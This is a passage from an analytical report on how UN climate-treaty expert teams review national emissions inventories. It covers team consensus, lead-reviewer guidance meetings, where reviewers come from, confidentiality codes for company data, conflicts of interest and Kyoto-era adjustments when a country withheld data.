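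The Paris rules replace nearly all of this with the single sentence about making "every effort" to find people with review experience, and they set no fixed term or list of skills for the role. There is a practical case for this, since the number of countries under review has grown from a few dozen to well over a hundred, and strict criteria would have excluded many of the developing-country experts whom rule 181 requires. But the looser rules leave much more to the secretariat's judgement.

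### When a team cannot agree

Under the service agreement, reviewers must work together "with a view to achieving consensus" on technical matters. If they cannot agree, which the agreement treats as exceptional, lead reviewers from other teams may help. These lead reviewers are not allowed to see any confidential information the team has received, which could make them much less useful in a dispute about that information.

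Neither the agreement nor the Paris rules provide for a vote, a casting vote or a dissenting opinion. The team has only two months to write its draft.

Consensus stops one hostile reviewer from pushing a finding into the report against everyone else's judgement, but it also lets one friendly reviewer hold up a finding that the others support. A team that is running out of time might then settle for milder wording, and readers of the report could not tell. The Paris rules limit this, because a team that finds a breach of a "shall" provision has to make a recommendation and cannot bargain it down to an encouragement. Reviewers have more room to bargain over whether a breach exists at all.

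A disagreement between the team and the Party is handled differently. Under Convention rule 66, everyone must try to agree on the text before publication. If they can't, the team keeps its finding and the Party may add its own explanation in a separate section of the report. Under the Kyoto Protocol, where a finding could change a country's official emissions figure, the Compliance Committee decided unresolved disputes over adjustments.

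The Paris procedure is closer to the Convention's, since the Party can comment on the draft but the team doesn't need its approval.

### How meetings turn disputed points into guidance

Lead reviewers meet once a year, and these meetings are the main way of keeping dozens of teams consistent. When teams or Parties raise difficult points during reviews, secretariat staff collect them in what they call knowledge hubs, organised by subject, and write background papers on those that need a common answer. Working groups of lead reviewers and other experts discuss the papers before the meeting. If the lead reviewers agree on an answer at the meeting, the secretariat adds it to the review guidance that later teams use.

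UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025) records agreement on seven such points at an online meeting in September 2025. One concerned countries that use a simple method for an important source of emissions.

The IPCC sorts its methods into tiers. Tier 1 is the simplest and usually relies on a default emission factor, while higher tiers need national data or models. The IPCC's guidelines expect a higher tier for key categories, the sources and sinks that matter most to a country's total, unless the country lacks the resources. Review teams had to decide what to write when a country had used tier 1 anyway. The lead reviewers settled on three answers:

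| What the Party has done | What the team should write |
|---|---|
| Explained in its inventory document that it lacked the resources for a higher tier | An encouragement to make every effort to use a higher tier |
| Left this out of the document but given clear evidence of it during the review | A recommendation to add the explanation, and an encouragement to use a higher tier |
| Given no such explanation at either stage | A recommendation to use an appropriate method or document the reasons for not doing so |

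Two countries with the same gap and the same evidence should now get the same finding, whichever team reviews them. The emission estimates are no more accurate than before. A country can avoid a recommendation by documenting its explanation well and keep using the same default factor. Counting recommendations to compare the quality of inventories therefore partly measures how well countries document their work.

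These meetings can also restrict what reviewers judge. In May 2026 the lead reviewers agreed on eight more points, according to the UNFCCC conclusions. One was that teams should not assess whether the conditions of a conditional climate target were met. A country promises to meet such a target only if it receives, for example, enough foreign finance. The country assesses the conditions itself, and if it reports that they were not fully met, the team normally does not assess progress towards the target. This keeps reviewers out of an argument about whether rich countries have paid enough, which would be hard to separate from politics. It also means that the country under review decides whether the team may assess its progress towards a conditional target.

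The lead reviewers sometimes fail to agree. In 2025 they couldn't decide what should happen to a country's baseline scenario (its projection of emissions without new policies) when the country recalculates its inventory, so they postponed the question to the next meeting. In the meantime, each team had to use its own judgement, though the treatment of the baseline can change how much progress a country appears to have made.

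The experts who will apply the guidance agree on it among themselves, and governments don't adopt it point by point. The formal conclusion is only that lead reviewers should "promote" it. Yet the guidance determines what counts as a breach in cases that the negotiated rules left open, which gives the experts who take part considerable influence. In 2025, 63 of the 83 lead reviewers whom the secretariat had invited took part. In 2026, 87 of 105 did, including 27 who joined remotely.

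### Where the lead reviewers come from

UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2026) for the May meeting gives a Party beside each name. It contains 85 names, two fewer than the total in the meeting's conclusions, from 57 Parties. Annex I Parties account for 41 of the lead reviewers and other Parties for 44. Grouping the Parties by region gives a less even picture:

| Region | From Annex I Parties | From other Parties | Total | Number of Parties |
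|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia, Türkiye and Georgia | 32 | 5 | 37 | 27 |
| Africa | 0 | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Asia | 4 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

No single country dominated the group of 85 lead reviewers. Brazil and Japan had the most, with four each, followed by China, Georgia, Italy, Mexico, South Africa and the United Kingdom, with three each. These eight Parties supplied 26 of the lead reviewers, or 31 per cent, and it takes at least 17 Parties to make up more than half.

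No lead reviewers there came from India or anywhere else in South Asia, or from the small island states in the Pacific. Five came from the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, with one each from Benin, Malawi, Sudan, Tanzania and Zambia. The 57 Parties represented are fewer than half of the 138 that have submitted a first report under the Paris Agreement, so most countries under review have no national among the people who agree on the guidance.

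Lead reviewers are split almost equally between the two country groups largely because rule 181 requires each team to have one from each group, so the secretariat has to recruit them in similar numbers. The split is much weaker evidence of the balance among ordinary team members. The last comparable figure for them is from August 2019, when experts from outside Annex I made up 41 per cent of the people eligible to review inventories. At the May 2026 meeting, 52 per cent of the lead reviewers were from outside Annex I. Because the two figures describe different groups of people, the difference between them isn't evidence of a trend.

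"Outside Annex I" also covers countries as different as Malawi and San Marino, a small and wealthy European state. A team with experts from San Marino and Italy could therefore satisfy the Convention's rule on country groups, although few people would say it balanced North and South.

The lead reviewers at these meetings change faster than the countries that send them. UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2024) covers the first of these meetings, held in April 2024. Among countries from Algeria to China in alphabetical order, 22 lead reviewers attended that year and 17 attended in 2026, with 11 people at both. All four of Brazil's lead reviewers in 2026 had been among its five in 2024, while Canada and Chile sent entirely different people. Attendance isn't the same as appointment, so some of those missing in 2026 may still lead reviews. But a turnover of about half in two years would make it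 harder for lead reviewers to provide the continuity expected of them under the rules.

Neither list records gender, and guessing it from first names across 57 countries would be unreliable. The lists therefore can't show whether the Paris rule on gender balance has made a difference.

### Personal capacity and government jobs

All three sets of rules require experts to serve in a personal capacity, so a reviewer from Japan is not supposed to represent Japan. The service agreement also requires reviewers to act in an "objective, neutral and professional manner". A reviewer who breaks the agreement loses their place on the team and may not take part in later reviews.

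The selection criteria, however, favour people whose employers will themselves be reviewed, possibly by a colleague of someone they have just reviewed. Compiling an inventory is the best preparation for checking one, and the Kyoto criteria required lead reviewers to have compiled one or managed the national arrangements for doing so. Government ministries and agencies, or institutes that work for them, do most of the compiling.

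People also move between roles. According to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute (2019), Lisa Hanle, who was lead author on its paper on reforming the reviews, has represented both the secretariat and the US government in climate negotiations on reporting and review. Careers like this produce knowledgeable reviewers, but they also mean that a fairly small professional community writes the rules, compiles the inventories and checks them.

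Reviewers might go easy on another country in the hope that its experts will do the same for theirs, or be hard on a country that treated their own harshly. A mixed team makes both less likely, since several people from different countries have to agree on the text. Publishing the reports also helps, because anyone who compares them can see when a finding is plainly out of line with the guidance.

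Two smaller details in the service agreement don't help reviewers' independence. Reviewers have no diplomatic privileges or immunities unless the Party under review agrees to grant them, so an expert on a country visit normally has no special legal protection there. And when an expert asks for a letter recognising their work, the secretariat sends a copy to the government contact or organisation that nominated them. The letter is probably useful to experts who need their employer's permission to do the next review, but it is also a reminder of who nominated them.

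Nationality rules work poorly for countries that act as a bloc. The European Union and its 27 member states share a climate target, which reviewers assess only when they review the EU's own report, but each member state counts as a separate Party when teams are selected. Of the 41 lead reviewers from Annex I Parties in May 2026, 23 came from the EU or one of its members. Every rule in the table above allows an Italian to review Spain, even though an error that understated Spain's emissions would also make Italy and the rest of the EU look closer to their shared target.

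### The preference for reviewers from the same region

In 2026 the secretariat began to give priority to experts from the region of the Party under review. Alma Jean, a team lead in the secretariat's review planning unit, said the aim was to shorten travel and lower costs in *Acquired experience and lessons learned from 2024 and 2025 reviews*, a presentation to the May meeting. Jean also listed other planning changes, such as spreading reviews over more weeks of the year and surveying experts less often about their availability.

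Lower costs help a process that depends on extra contributions from governments. Choosing reviewers from nearby probably has other benefits too. They are more likely to speak the Party's language, as rule 177 calls for, and to know its farming systems or forests. If the secretariat picks more Africans to review African countries, more of them will also gain the experience that ran out first in the example of the ten experts.

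A review in Kigali in May 2026 shows the appeal of the regional approach. A team reviewed the reports of Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda together, the first time the secretariat had organised such a group review for least developed countries. Five representatives of each country received training on the reporting tools during the same visit. The lead reviewers liked the result and asked for more such reviews. For group reviews, rule 178 directs the secretariat to "strive to include" experts from the least developed countries and small island states, so here the preference for nearby reviewers has a basis in the negotiated rules.

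Elsewhere, the regional preference is in tension with the aim of geographical balance. Rule 178 requires balance only as far as possible, so the preference doesn't break the rule, but a team drawn mostly from one region has fewer people who will question practices common there. If several neighbouring countries use the same doubtful emission factor for cattle, a reviewer from one of them may not notice anything wrong with it.

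The rule on lead reviewers provides some protection, but unevenly. Africa has no developed countries in the treaty's sense, so an African Party will always have at least one lead reviewer from another continent. Europe has both developed and developing countries. Georgia and Moldova, which are outside Annex I, had four lead reviewers between them in May 2026, and the secretariat could pair any of them with a western European to review a European Party. For a review of Spain, 35 lead reviewers from the wider European region would be available after excluding Spain's own two, and 21 of those came from the EU or another member state that shares Spain's target.

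A preference for nearby experts makes it more likely that a reviewer will be proposed for a country hostile to their own. Russia and Ukraine, for example, each had one lead reviewer at the meeting. The definition of a conflict of interest concerns an expert's personal interests and doesn't mention wars or disputes between governments. The secretariat would presumably avoid sending either of them to review the other's country, but the rules leave that to its common sense.

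We don't know how much any of this affects findings. Jean's slides cite no evidence on whether reviewers from a country's own region judge its inventory differently from reviewers further away, and the lead reviewers' conclusions from 2025 and 2026 cite no study of nationality effects. A simple comparison of past review reports would be hard to interpret because the secretariat doesn't assign experts at random and inventory quality differs between regions. A high number of recommendations could reflect a strict team or a weak inventory.

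The secretariat could use the second round of reports, due at the end of December 2026, to test whether the cheaper teams, with more experts from the region, are as strict as the others. When two equally qualified experts are free, one from the region and one from outside it, the secretariat could choose between them by lot. After a few dozen reviews, it could compare the findings sector by sector, because one or two people often review a whole sector. It would lose part of the travel savings on those reviews.

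## How confidential data are handled during a review

A country can let reviewers see the parts of its inventory that it keeps confidential. In 2003 the Conference of the Parties adopted a code of practice on who may read confidential data, where and for how long, and every reviewer signs an agreement to follow it. The secretariat has since written a new code for reviews under the Paris Agreement. The new code largely replaces a locked filing cabinet with an encrypted computer system.

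### How an emissions figure can reveal a company's output

Adipic acid is an ingredient of nylon. Making it gives off nitrous oxide (N2O), which warms the climate about 265 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Suppose a country has a single adipic acid plant that makes 50,000 tonnes a year and has no equipment to destroy the gas. The IPCC's default emission factor is 300 kg of N2O per tonne of acid, or 0.3 tonnes:

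50,000 tonnes of acid × 0.3 = 15,000 tonnes of N2O

That is equivalent to about 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The factor is public, so if the country publishes the plant's emissions, anyone can reverse the calculation:

15,000 tonnes of N2O ÷ 0.3 = 50,000 tonnes of acid

If a plant's output is disclosed, a competitor that knows the plant's capacity can work out how much of it is idle, and a big customer can use the output figure when negotiating prices. The government may also have obtained the figure under a law that requires it to keep the company's data secret.

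The calculation is less revealing if the plant destroys some of its gas. With equipment that removes 90 per cent, the plant would emit 1,500 tonnes. An outsider who wrongly assumed 95 per cent would conclude that it made 100,000 tonnes of acid, twice the real figure. Reviewers also need to know the removal rate, because if the equipment removed only 80 per cent, the plant would emit 3,000 tonnes, double what the country reported. To check the estimate, they need the plant's output and its equipment records, which the company wants to protect.

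The Paris rules let the country enter "C", for confidential, instead of the number, and merge the plant's emissions into a larger total. Hiding one number may not be enough. If the tables show 18,000 tonnes of N2O from the whole chemical industry and 3,000 tonnes from nitric acid, the only other source, a reader can subtract to find the hidden number, so the country would have to hide the nitric acid figure as well. If a total covers only two plants, each owner can subtract its own emissions to find the other's. For this reason, according to UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential information by international treaty bodies and organizations* (2002), statistics published under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, must combine at least three data points.

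Secrecy affects only a small part of most inventories. UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003) found that only 13 Parties had claimed confidentiality, or merged figures to protect individual ones, in their submissions for 2000 to 2002. Most of the claims concerned industry:

| Part of the inventory | Number of Parties |
|---|---|
| Chemical industry, including adipic acid | 6 |
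| Metal production | 6 |
| Use of fluorinated gases, including in semiconductor factories | 5 |
| Mineral products, such as cement, lime and glass | 2 |
| Leaks of gas from solid fuels | 2 |
| Fuel burning, checked against national fuel supply | 1 |
| Fuels used as raw materials | 1 |
| Production of HCFC-22, a refrigerant | 1 |

The rows add up to more than 13 because some Parties made several claims. The 2002 technical paper predicted no confidential data in agriculture, land use or waste, but some in military emissions. It also noted that a national fuel total can be public while the company survey answers used to calculate it are confidential. Reviewers who examine the total closely may therefore see confidential data that are not in the inventory.

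### The plant's file under the 2003 code

Under the Convention, a Party can mark information as confidential, and the secretariat must then combine it with other data before passing it to any review body. In UNFCCC's *Views on the treatment of confidential data during the review activities* (2002), the United States argued that if every Party insisted on this right, review teams would never receive confidential data and would need no rules for handling it. The rules were for governments willing to show reviewers more than they had to, and the United States wanted those governments to have a guarantee of protection.

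UNFCCC's *Code of Practice for the Treatment of Confidential Information* (2003) provided that guarantee for Annex I inventories, and Parties later applied it to reviews under the Kyoto Protocol. The code is only two pages long, and the UNFCCC implementing procedures fill in the practical details. If the country agreed to send the adipic acid plant's file to Bonn for a centralised review, the process would go like this:

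1. The country's focal point signs a notice that the data are confidential and attaches the legal basis, such as a law on business statistics. The secretariat replies with a written assurance that it will protect them.
2. The country sends the file on paper, separately from the rest of the inventory, with "Confidential" on the cover page.
3. The secretariat logs the date, the country and a document number, and locks the file in a cabinet used only for confidential papers. Staff do not enter the figures in the emissions database.
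4. The manager of the inventory programme decides who needs to know. For this file, that would normally mean the industry reviewer, the two lead reviewers and the staff member coordinating the review. The manager also checks that none of the reviewers has disclosed a conflict of interest.
5. The reviewers read the file under the coordinator's supervision. They may not copy it or take it away. If the team is meeting in another building, the coordinator carries the file there in a sealed envelope and keeps it under supervision throughout.
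6. After the review week, the reviewers can no longer see the file. They may not put its contents in the published report, and any internal notes that repeat the figures become confidential too.

The secretariat knew in 2003 that paper was old-fashioned, but it considered encryption feasible and not worth the cost for so little data. Keeping the confidential file separate also made staff less likely to publish it by accident, and they did not have to treat the whole inventory as secret.

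The need-to-know rule protects the company by limiting how many people see its data, but it makes the review less of a team effort. All the reviewers are responsible for the report, but in this example those covering energy, agriculture, land use and waste never see the evidence on what may be the country's largest source of N2O and have to trust the three colleagues who do.

The time limit also means that the industry reviewer has to finish checking the plant's figures by the end of the week, but the country may dispute the finding much later, when it comments on the draft. By then the reviewer can't go back to the file or to any notes that contain its figures.

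Parties left out some safeguards that the secretariat had suggested. The secretariat's draft would have required reviewers who handled confidential data to be "trained and tested" on the procedures, but the adopted code requires only instruction and training. The secretariat also thought a report should mention when the team had considered confidential data and give any relevant conclusions. The code requires only that the data themselves stay out of the report, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the reviewers checked the plant's output or saw only the merged total.

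### Desk, centralised and in-country reviews

The two codes treat visits to a country in much the same way, but they differ sharply on reviews done elsewhere:

| Format | 2003 code and procedures | Paris Agreement code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Desk review | The secretariat sends reviewers no confidential data | The Party may send data through the review's electronic system |
| Centralised review | Authorised reviewers read a paper file under supervision, during the review week only | The Party may send data through the same system, and reviewers may have access until the review process ends |
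| In-country review | The Party may show data under its own supervision and procedures, during the visit only | The Party may still do this and keep the data |

Governments disagreed from the start about whether reviewers should receive confidential data during desk reviews. In 2002 New Zealand and Canada were willing to let reviewers receive the data at home if Parties could agree on adequate protection. The United States said this should happen "under no circumstance", because the secretariat could not make sure that reviewers followed the procedures. The secretariat agreed with the United States. It argued that little would be lost by withholding the data, since desk reviews then took place only in the two years after an in-country review, when a team would recently have had a chance to see the data.

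An in-country visit suits the plant's owner best, because officials can watch the reviewers read the file. The reviewers can also ask the compilers how they measured the equipment's performance. Under the 2003 procedures, visiting teams were to make every effort to settle questions about confidential data before leaving, because they would not see the data again.

The Paris code goes further and instructs the secretariat to have reviewers view confidential data on the host country's premises as much as possible, so that less of it enters UNFCCC systems. The team can file a summary of its discussions if the summary reveals no confidential data. For example, the summary might state that the reviewers compared a plant's output with its emissions and found them consistent, without giving either number. A later team would know that the reviewers had checked, but would have to see the data again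 to judge how well.

### What the Paris Agreement code changed

The new rules, known as the Article 13 code of practice, cover all information that a country marks as confidential in its biennial transparency report or during the review, including data on its climate target or on support for other countries. Version 1.1 dates from 14 August 2025. Reviews of carbon trading between countries have their own, similar code.

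Under the UNFCCC code, a country with an adipic acid plant can upload a file of the plant's data, label it as confidential in the metadata or with a watermark, and alert the secretariat. The system must be encrypted and open only to people who need the data. Reviewers may not copy the file or save it anywhere else. Staff are briefed on the code every year. They may not forward confidential documents to personal email accounts, and if they have to print something, they must use a printer that requires a PIN.

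Encryption protects the file from outsiders who intercept it or break into the system, but it does little against a reviewer who has permission to read it. In 2003 a staff member had to be present whenever reviewers opened the file in Bonn. The new Article 13 code doesn't require this, and in a desk review it would hardly be possible. A reviewer at home could photograph the screen, and the secretariat would probably never know. The United States opposed sending data to desk reviewers in 2002 because of this risk, which remains under the new code.

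There are good practical reasons for accepting it. Far more countries now send in reports, and posting paper files to Bonn from all of them would be slow and carry risks too. Because access lasts until the end of the process, rather than only during the review week, the industry reviewer can reopen the file when the country comments on the draft. This seems a reasonable trade-off for data on a chemical plant's output. A country that disagrees can choose to show the data only during a visit, or not at all.

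The code also requires the secretariat to keep a Confidential Assets Register. For each item, the register gives the year, the Party, the broad subject and the category of information. This makes it useful for counting how often Parties share confidential information, but less useful for tracing a leak. The 2003 log recorded each time someone signed a document out and returned it. The new code doesn't require an equivalent record of who opened a file and when, although the UNFCCC's 2002 technical paper had pointed out that passwords could make such tracking automatic. The secretariat's system may well keep such a record anyway.

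Another change is that the Article 13 code exempts data from reviews from a general UNFCCC guideline that automatically declassifies confidential information after 20 years. If someone asks for the adipic acid file after 20 years, the secretariat must get the country's consent before releasing it. The country can refuse without giving a reason, so it could keep the file closed indefinitely.

That is more protection than the plant needs. A production figure from 2024 will have almost no commercial value in 2044, but a historian of climate policy might find it useful. However, the same rule covers military data, some of which may stay sensitive for longer. A single rule also means the secretariat doesn't have to judge when each piece of data stops being sensitive. In 2003 the secretariat suggested that each claim should state how long the country wanted protection, which would have distinguished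 between the two cases, but the adopted code doesn't require this.

Governments adopted the 2003 code through a decision of the Conference of the Parties. The secretariat drafted the Article 13 code, and lead reviewers considered its proposals in 2024. The secretariat can revise this code as necessary and then notify the Parties. This makes it easy to update the code for new technology, but a government that agreed to share data under one version has no formal vote on the next.

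### What reviewers sign

Reviewers can't start work on a country's report until the secretariat has received their signed service agreement. On its last page, they tick a box to say whether they have a potential conflict of interest and explain any they have. They also initial promises to keep what they learn confidential and to use it only for the review.

If a reviewer declares a conflict at this stage, the secretariat moves them to another team. If the conflict emerges after the review has started, the secretariat tries to move them to another team or to a different country within the same team. When neither is possible, the reviewer may stay but must keep out of discussions about confidential data. On a small team, if the only industry reviewer has to withdraw from the discussion of the adipic acid plant, the lead reviewers may be the only people left to check it, and neither may know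 much about chemical production.

Reviewers must continue to protect confidential data after the review ends. They also promise not to keep copies on their own computers, and they may not disclose any unpublished information unless both the country and the secretariat agree.

The current agreement is stricter than the one it replaced. UNFCCC's *Agreement for Expert Review Services*, which reviewers of Annex I inventories had to sign from 2004, barred them from discussing the review or its findings with outsiders "while the review is being conducted". The current agreement omits those words. Read literally, it bars reviewers from ever telling outsiders how a review went. That protects candid discussion within the team and gives a country some assurance that nobody will attack it in the press afterwards. But a reviewer who believed colleagues had softened a finding under pressure would have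 no right to say so publicly, even if no trade secret was involved.

The penalties have changed as well:

| | Agreement from 2004 | Agreement in the 2025 code |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the review after a breach | Possible ("may result in") | Automatic ("will result in") |
| Ban from future reviews | Not mentioned | Automatic |
| Legal immunity | Not mentioned | None, unless the Party under review agrees |

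Both codes require the secretariat to warn reviewers that they may be personally liable if they disclose secrets. UNFCCC's *Agreement for expert review services* (2004), an earlier draft of the old agreement, warned specifically of possible claims by third parties, which could include the owner of a chemical plant. The published version mentioned personal liability and "legal consequences" but not third parties.

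The immunity clause is newer still, since it does not appear in the draft agreement in UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling*, a background paper for the 2024 meeting of lead reviewers. Because reviewers lack immunity, the warning about liability carries some weight, but an honest reviewer whose findings annoy the host country is just as exposed to legal action. The secretariat, which organised the review, keeps its own immunities, so the individual reviewer carries more of the legal risk than it does.

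Even so, the country under review might struggle to punish a leak, because the agreement doesn't say which country's courts would hear a case or which law would apply. If a reviewer leaked the file from home, and their country owned a competing plant, they might never be taken to court.

### Why each country decides what is secret

Under the Article 13 code, only the Party can designate information as confidential, and reviewers and secretariat staff have no part in the decision. The 2003 code required a Party to document its reasons, including the relevant laws, but the Article 13 code weakens this to "should". Neither code gives the secretariat a way to reject a claim.

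A country could misuse confidentiality. Suppose the equipment at the adipic acid plant broke down for half the year, and the government marked the file as confidential to avoid embarrassment. If it still showed the file to reviewers, they could find the error and recommend a correction, but the public would learn much less because the report could not include the figures behind the recommendation. If the government refused to show the file, it would be much harder for reviewers to find the error.

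The 2002 technical paper had recommended tighter rules, under which exceptions to openness would be clearly defined and someone would weigh the harm from disclosure against the public's interest in knowing. It also described treaties under which a secretariat can itself classify information. Under the Convention, the Conference of the Parties is to set criteria for confidentiality, but the 2003 code still described them as "to be established".

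The main argument for leaving the decision to governments is that they share the data voluntarily. If the secretariat could overrule a confidentiality claim, a government could stop sending the file, and reviewers would lose access to the evidence. The United States took this view in 2002, when it argued that a country's claim should count as valid until the Conference of the Parties adopted criteria, as long as the country gave a reason. Governments must also follow their own laws. An official who collected the plant's figures under a promise of secrecy can't break that promise just because the secretariat disagrees with it.

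To check a confidentiality claim, the secretariat would also need to know the adipic acid market well enough to tell whether a competitor could profit from the confidential figure. That would be a poor use of scarce staff for a small number of claims each year. The case for an outside check is stronger where a country's confidentiality claims cover a large share of its emissions. Requiring countries to explain their claims to the review team would at least discourage the weakest ones, even if the team had no right to overrule them.

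### Undeclared conflicts and light penalties

The secretariat relies on reviewers to declare their own conflicts of interest. If an industry reviewer who also advises a rival producer of adipic acid ticks the "do not have" box, the code does not require anyone to check. Under the 2003 procedures, the manager verified only that the reviewer had not disclosed a conflict.

Reviewers can also make honest mistakes about whether they have a conflict, because the definition covers only personal interests. A reviewer whose ministry promotes the chemical industry at home might sincerely believe they have no personal interest in another country's plant, even though the plant's owner would probably think they do.

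Checking every reviewer's finances and clients would cost far more than the secretariat can afford, and many experts would object to it. Self-declaration is cheap and still has some value, because a reviewer who lies on the form has broken the agreement even if nobody can prove a leak. The secretariat could improve it modestly by asking only the few people who are about to see a company's data to list their employers and paid clients from the past few years.

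The penalties are harder to fix. Someone who reviews inventories on top of a full-time job would lose reputation and interesting work if banned, but not their livelihood. An organisation that employs its own inspectors, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's secretariat, can at least dismiss them.

An automatic ban may also deter less than it seems to. The agreement applies the same penalty to any failure to comply with its conditions, which include doing everything possible to meet deadlines. Taken literally, this would require the secretariat to ban a reviewer who didn't try hard enough to finish on time. Because so few qualified people are available, the secretariat has a reason to overlook minor breaches, and perhaps to avoid calling something a breach.

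Light penalties make more sense when the secrets are worth little. By the time a reviewer sees the adipic acid plant's output, the figure is usually at least about two years old, and competitors may have learnt roughly the same figure from customers or trade statistics. Few people would risk their professional reputation to sell it. Heavier penalties might deter honest volunteers and their employers without preventing many leaks.

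That reasoning fails for more valuable secrets. Details of military fuel use could interest a foreign intelligence service, which might pay a reviewer well or put pressure on them at home. A ban would also come too late to protect an AI training log, because a rival could keep using any useful method it had copied. To protect data like these, governments would need to limit what reviewers could see or take away.

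### No recorded breach, and very few figures

There seems to be no public record of a reviewer leaking confidential inventory data. Lead reviewers concluded in 2024 that the procedures in the 2003 code had "successfully served" for nearly two decades (UNFCCC, 2024). They were well placed to hear about serious problems, but they were judging a system they took part in and gave no figures.

The lack of known breaches is only weak evidence that the rules work. If a competitor learnt that the plant had made 50,000 tonnes, the owner might never find out. Even if it did, it would have trouble showing that the number came from a reviewer rather than a supplier or former employee. A government that suspected a reviewer might prefer to complain privately.

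A leak might also go undiscovered or unreported under these rules. In 2003 the secretariat proposed that violations of the standards of conduct be reported to the government that had nominated the expert, but neither code includes this. The Article 13 code cuts off a reviewer's access after a breach, but it sets out no procedure for investigating a suspected one and doesn't require the secretariat to tell the country whose data leaked. These omissions probably matter more to the owner of the adipic acid plant than the mild penalties do, because a company that knows about a leak can at least change its prices or go to court.

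Figures on how often reviewers see confidential data are also missing. The count of 13 Parties predates the code and covers Parties that withheld or merged data, not those that showed it to a review team. At the time, the secretariat expected that Parties might submit more confidential data once its protection was guaranteed, but nobody appears to have published figures that would show whether they did.

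The secretariat has at least reported to lead reviewers on the code and the service agreements, in a presentation listed in the programme of UNFCCC's *Second Meeting of Lead Reviewers of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). The meeting's conclusions record only that lead reviewers noted the information and invited the secretariat to continue.

Researchers could count how often each country enters "C" in the public tables. This would show where countries withhold numbers, but not whether any reviewer saw them. The Confidential Assets Register should contain most of the information on reviewer access, at least for data that reach the secretariat. An annual count of its entries by subject, without country names, would reveal no trade secrets and would take staff very little time. It would miss files that countries show during visits but never hand over, so review teams would have to report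 those separately.

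## What reviewers can conclude when data are secret or withheld

A government can keep a company's figures private by publishing them only as part of the total for a larger category. It can then either show reviewers the separate figures or withhold them from reviewers too. The public tables look identical in both cases, but reviewers can check far less when they see only the total.

### What reviewers can check

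Suppose a country has one ammonia plant and one calcium carbide plant, which emit 1.6 million and 0.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The country publishes only the sum, 2 million tonnes. Reviewers can still confirm that the sum is carried correctly into the national total, read how the country calculated it, and look for odd jumps between years. But they lose one of their most useful tests, the implied emission factor:

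implied emission factor = reported emissions ÷ activity

If reviewers learn that the ammonia plant made 1 million tonnes, they can calculate that it emitted 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of ammonia and compare that rate with the IPCC default and with plants elsewhere. They can't do this with the merged figure because they have no sensible quantity to divide it by.

Errors can also cancel out. If the country overstates the ammonia plant's emissions by 100,000 tonnes and understates the carbide plant's by the same amount, the total is right. When the carbide plant closes, the country will report 1.7 million tonnes instead of the correct 1.6 million, and reviewers will have had no chance to detect the error beforehand.

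| Check | Merged total only | Detail shown to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Are both plants included? | Only from the country's own description | Yes |
| Do emissions jump without explanation? | For the two plants together | For each plant |
| Are emissions per tonne of product plausible? | No | Yes |
| Does output match international statistics? | No | Yes, if such statistics exist |
| Are the plant's records genuine? | No | Only as far as reviewers can inspect them |

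The UNFCCC pointed out that countries with big industries can merge data more easily because they can combine several similar plants. A country with a single plant may have to merge its data with unrelated data, which gives reviewers a less meaningful number. So a total may be hard to check only because the country is small.

### Early experience and the arguments of 2002

There is little evidence on how much secrecy hindered the first reviews. A 2003 UNFCCC note counted 13 Parties with confidential or merged data, mostly in the chemical and metal industries, but it does not name them or describe any review that was hindered. The secretariat expected the amount of such data to stay small, but it counted confidentiality claims rather than tonnes of emissions, and one claim about a large smelter could matter more than several about minor sources.

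When the Parties were invited to comment on the problem in 2002, the UNFCCC received only two submissions from governments. In a joint submission, New Zealand and Canada argued that other governments reading the reports should be able to assess the data behind a review team's conclusions. They asked the secretariat to look for ways to publish as much as possible without revealing confidential data, for example in aggregated form.

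Both submissions accepted aggregation. New Zealand and Canada saw it as a way to tell readers more, while the United States saw aggregated data as the most a government had to provide and regarded any further access as voluntary.

The secretariat's study of other treaties suggested a third option, based on a similar arrangement under the Montreal Protocol. Companies could send their figures to an independent body, which would combine them before anyone else saw them. None of the three governments asked for this arrangement, which would have kept company data from foreign reviewers but required them to trust the independent body's calculations.

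### The Kyoto rule on refused access

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that refused access could end up with a higher official emissions figure and so need more allowances.

A country could merge confidential data in its public tables, because the UNFCCC review guidelines treated a lack of detail as a problem "unless an issue of confidentiality exists". But once the country had been assured that its data would be kept secret, it had to give the review team enough access to judge the estimate. If it didn't provide the necessary data, the rule was that the team "shall assume" that the estimate broke the IPCC guidelines. This rule made no exception for trade secrets, or for national laws that forbade officials to share them.

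The team could then replace the estimate, but only after giving the country a chance to put things right:

1. The team sent the country a list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date.
2. The country had six weeks to respond and could submit a revised estimate.
3. If the problem remained, the team calculated an adjustment and sent a draft report within eight weeks.
4. The country had four weeks to accept or reject the adjustment. Silence counted as acceptance.
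5. The team finished its report within another four weeks. If the country had rejected the adjustment, the Compliance Committee decided.

The calculation was deliberately cautious. The team's first choice was the simplest IPCC method, using international statistics if it had no usable national data. It then multiplied the result by a conservativeness factor:

adjusted estimate = basic estimate × conservativeness factor

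Suppose the team estimates 2.1 million tonnes for the ammonia and carbide plants, and the factor is 1.2 (both numbers are made up). The adjusted estimate is 2.52 million tonnes, against the 2 million that the country reported. For the base year, whose emissions were used to calculate a country's allowance under the Protocol, the cautious adjustment was downward, because a lower estimate gave the country a smaller allowance. A factor of 0.8 would give 1.68 million tonnes.

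An honest country would lose 520,000 tonnes a year by refusing to show the records, so it would probably show them unless the secret was worth more than that. But if the plants really emitted 2.8 million tonnes, the country would do better to refuse and accept the reviewers' cautious estimate of 2.52 million. The team therefore couldn't tell whether a refusal meant that the secret was valuable or that the true figure was higher than the estimate.

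The team might also struggle to find any statistics, because the recommended international sources mostly held figures that governments had supplied. A government that hid a plant's output from reviewers had probably left it out of those figures too. The fallback methods included extending a trend from earlier years and using averages from similar countries.

Still, an adjustment had the big advantage that other governments could check it. The report had to set out the data, assumptions and method behind the adjustment, so anyone who doubted the number could recalculate it without having to trust reviewers who had seen a secret file.

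### When access came later

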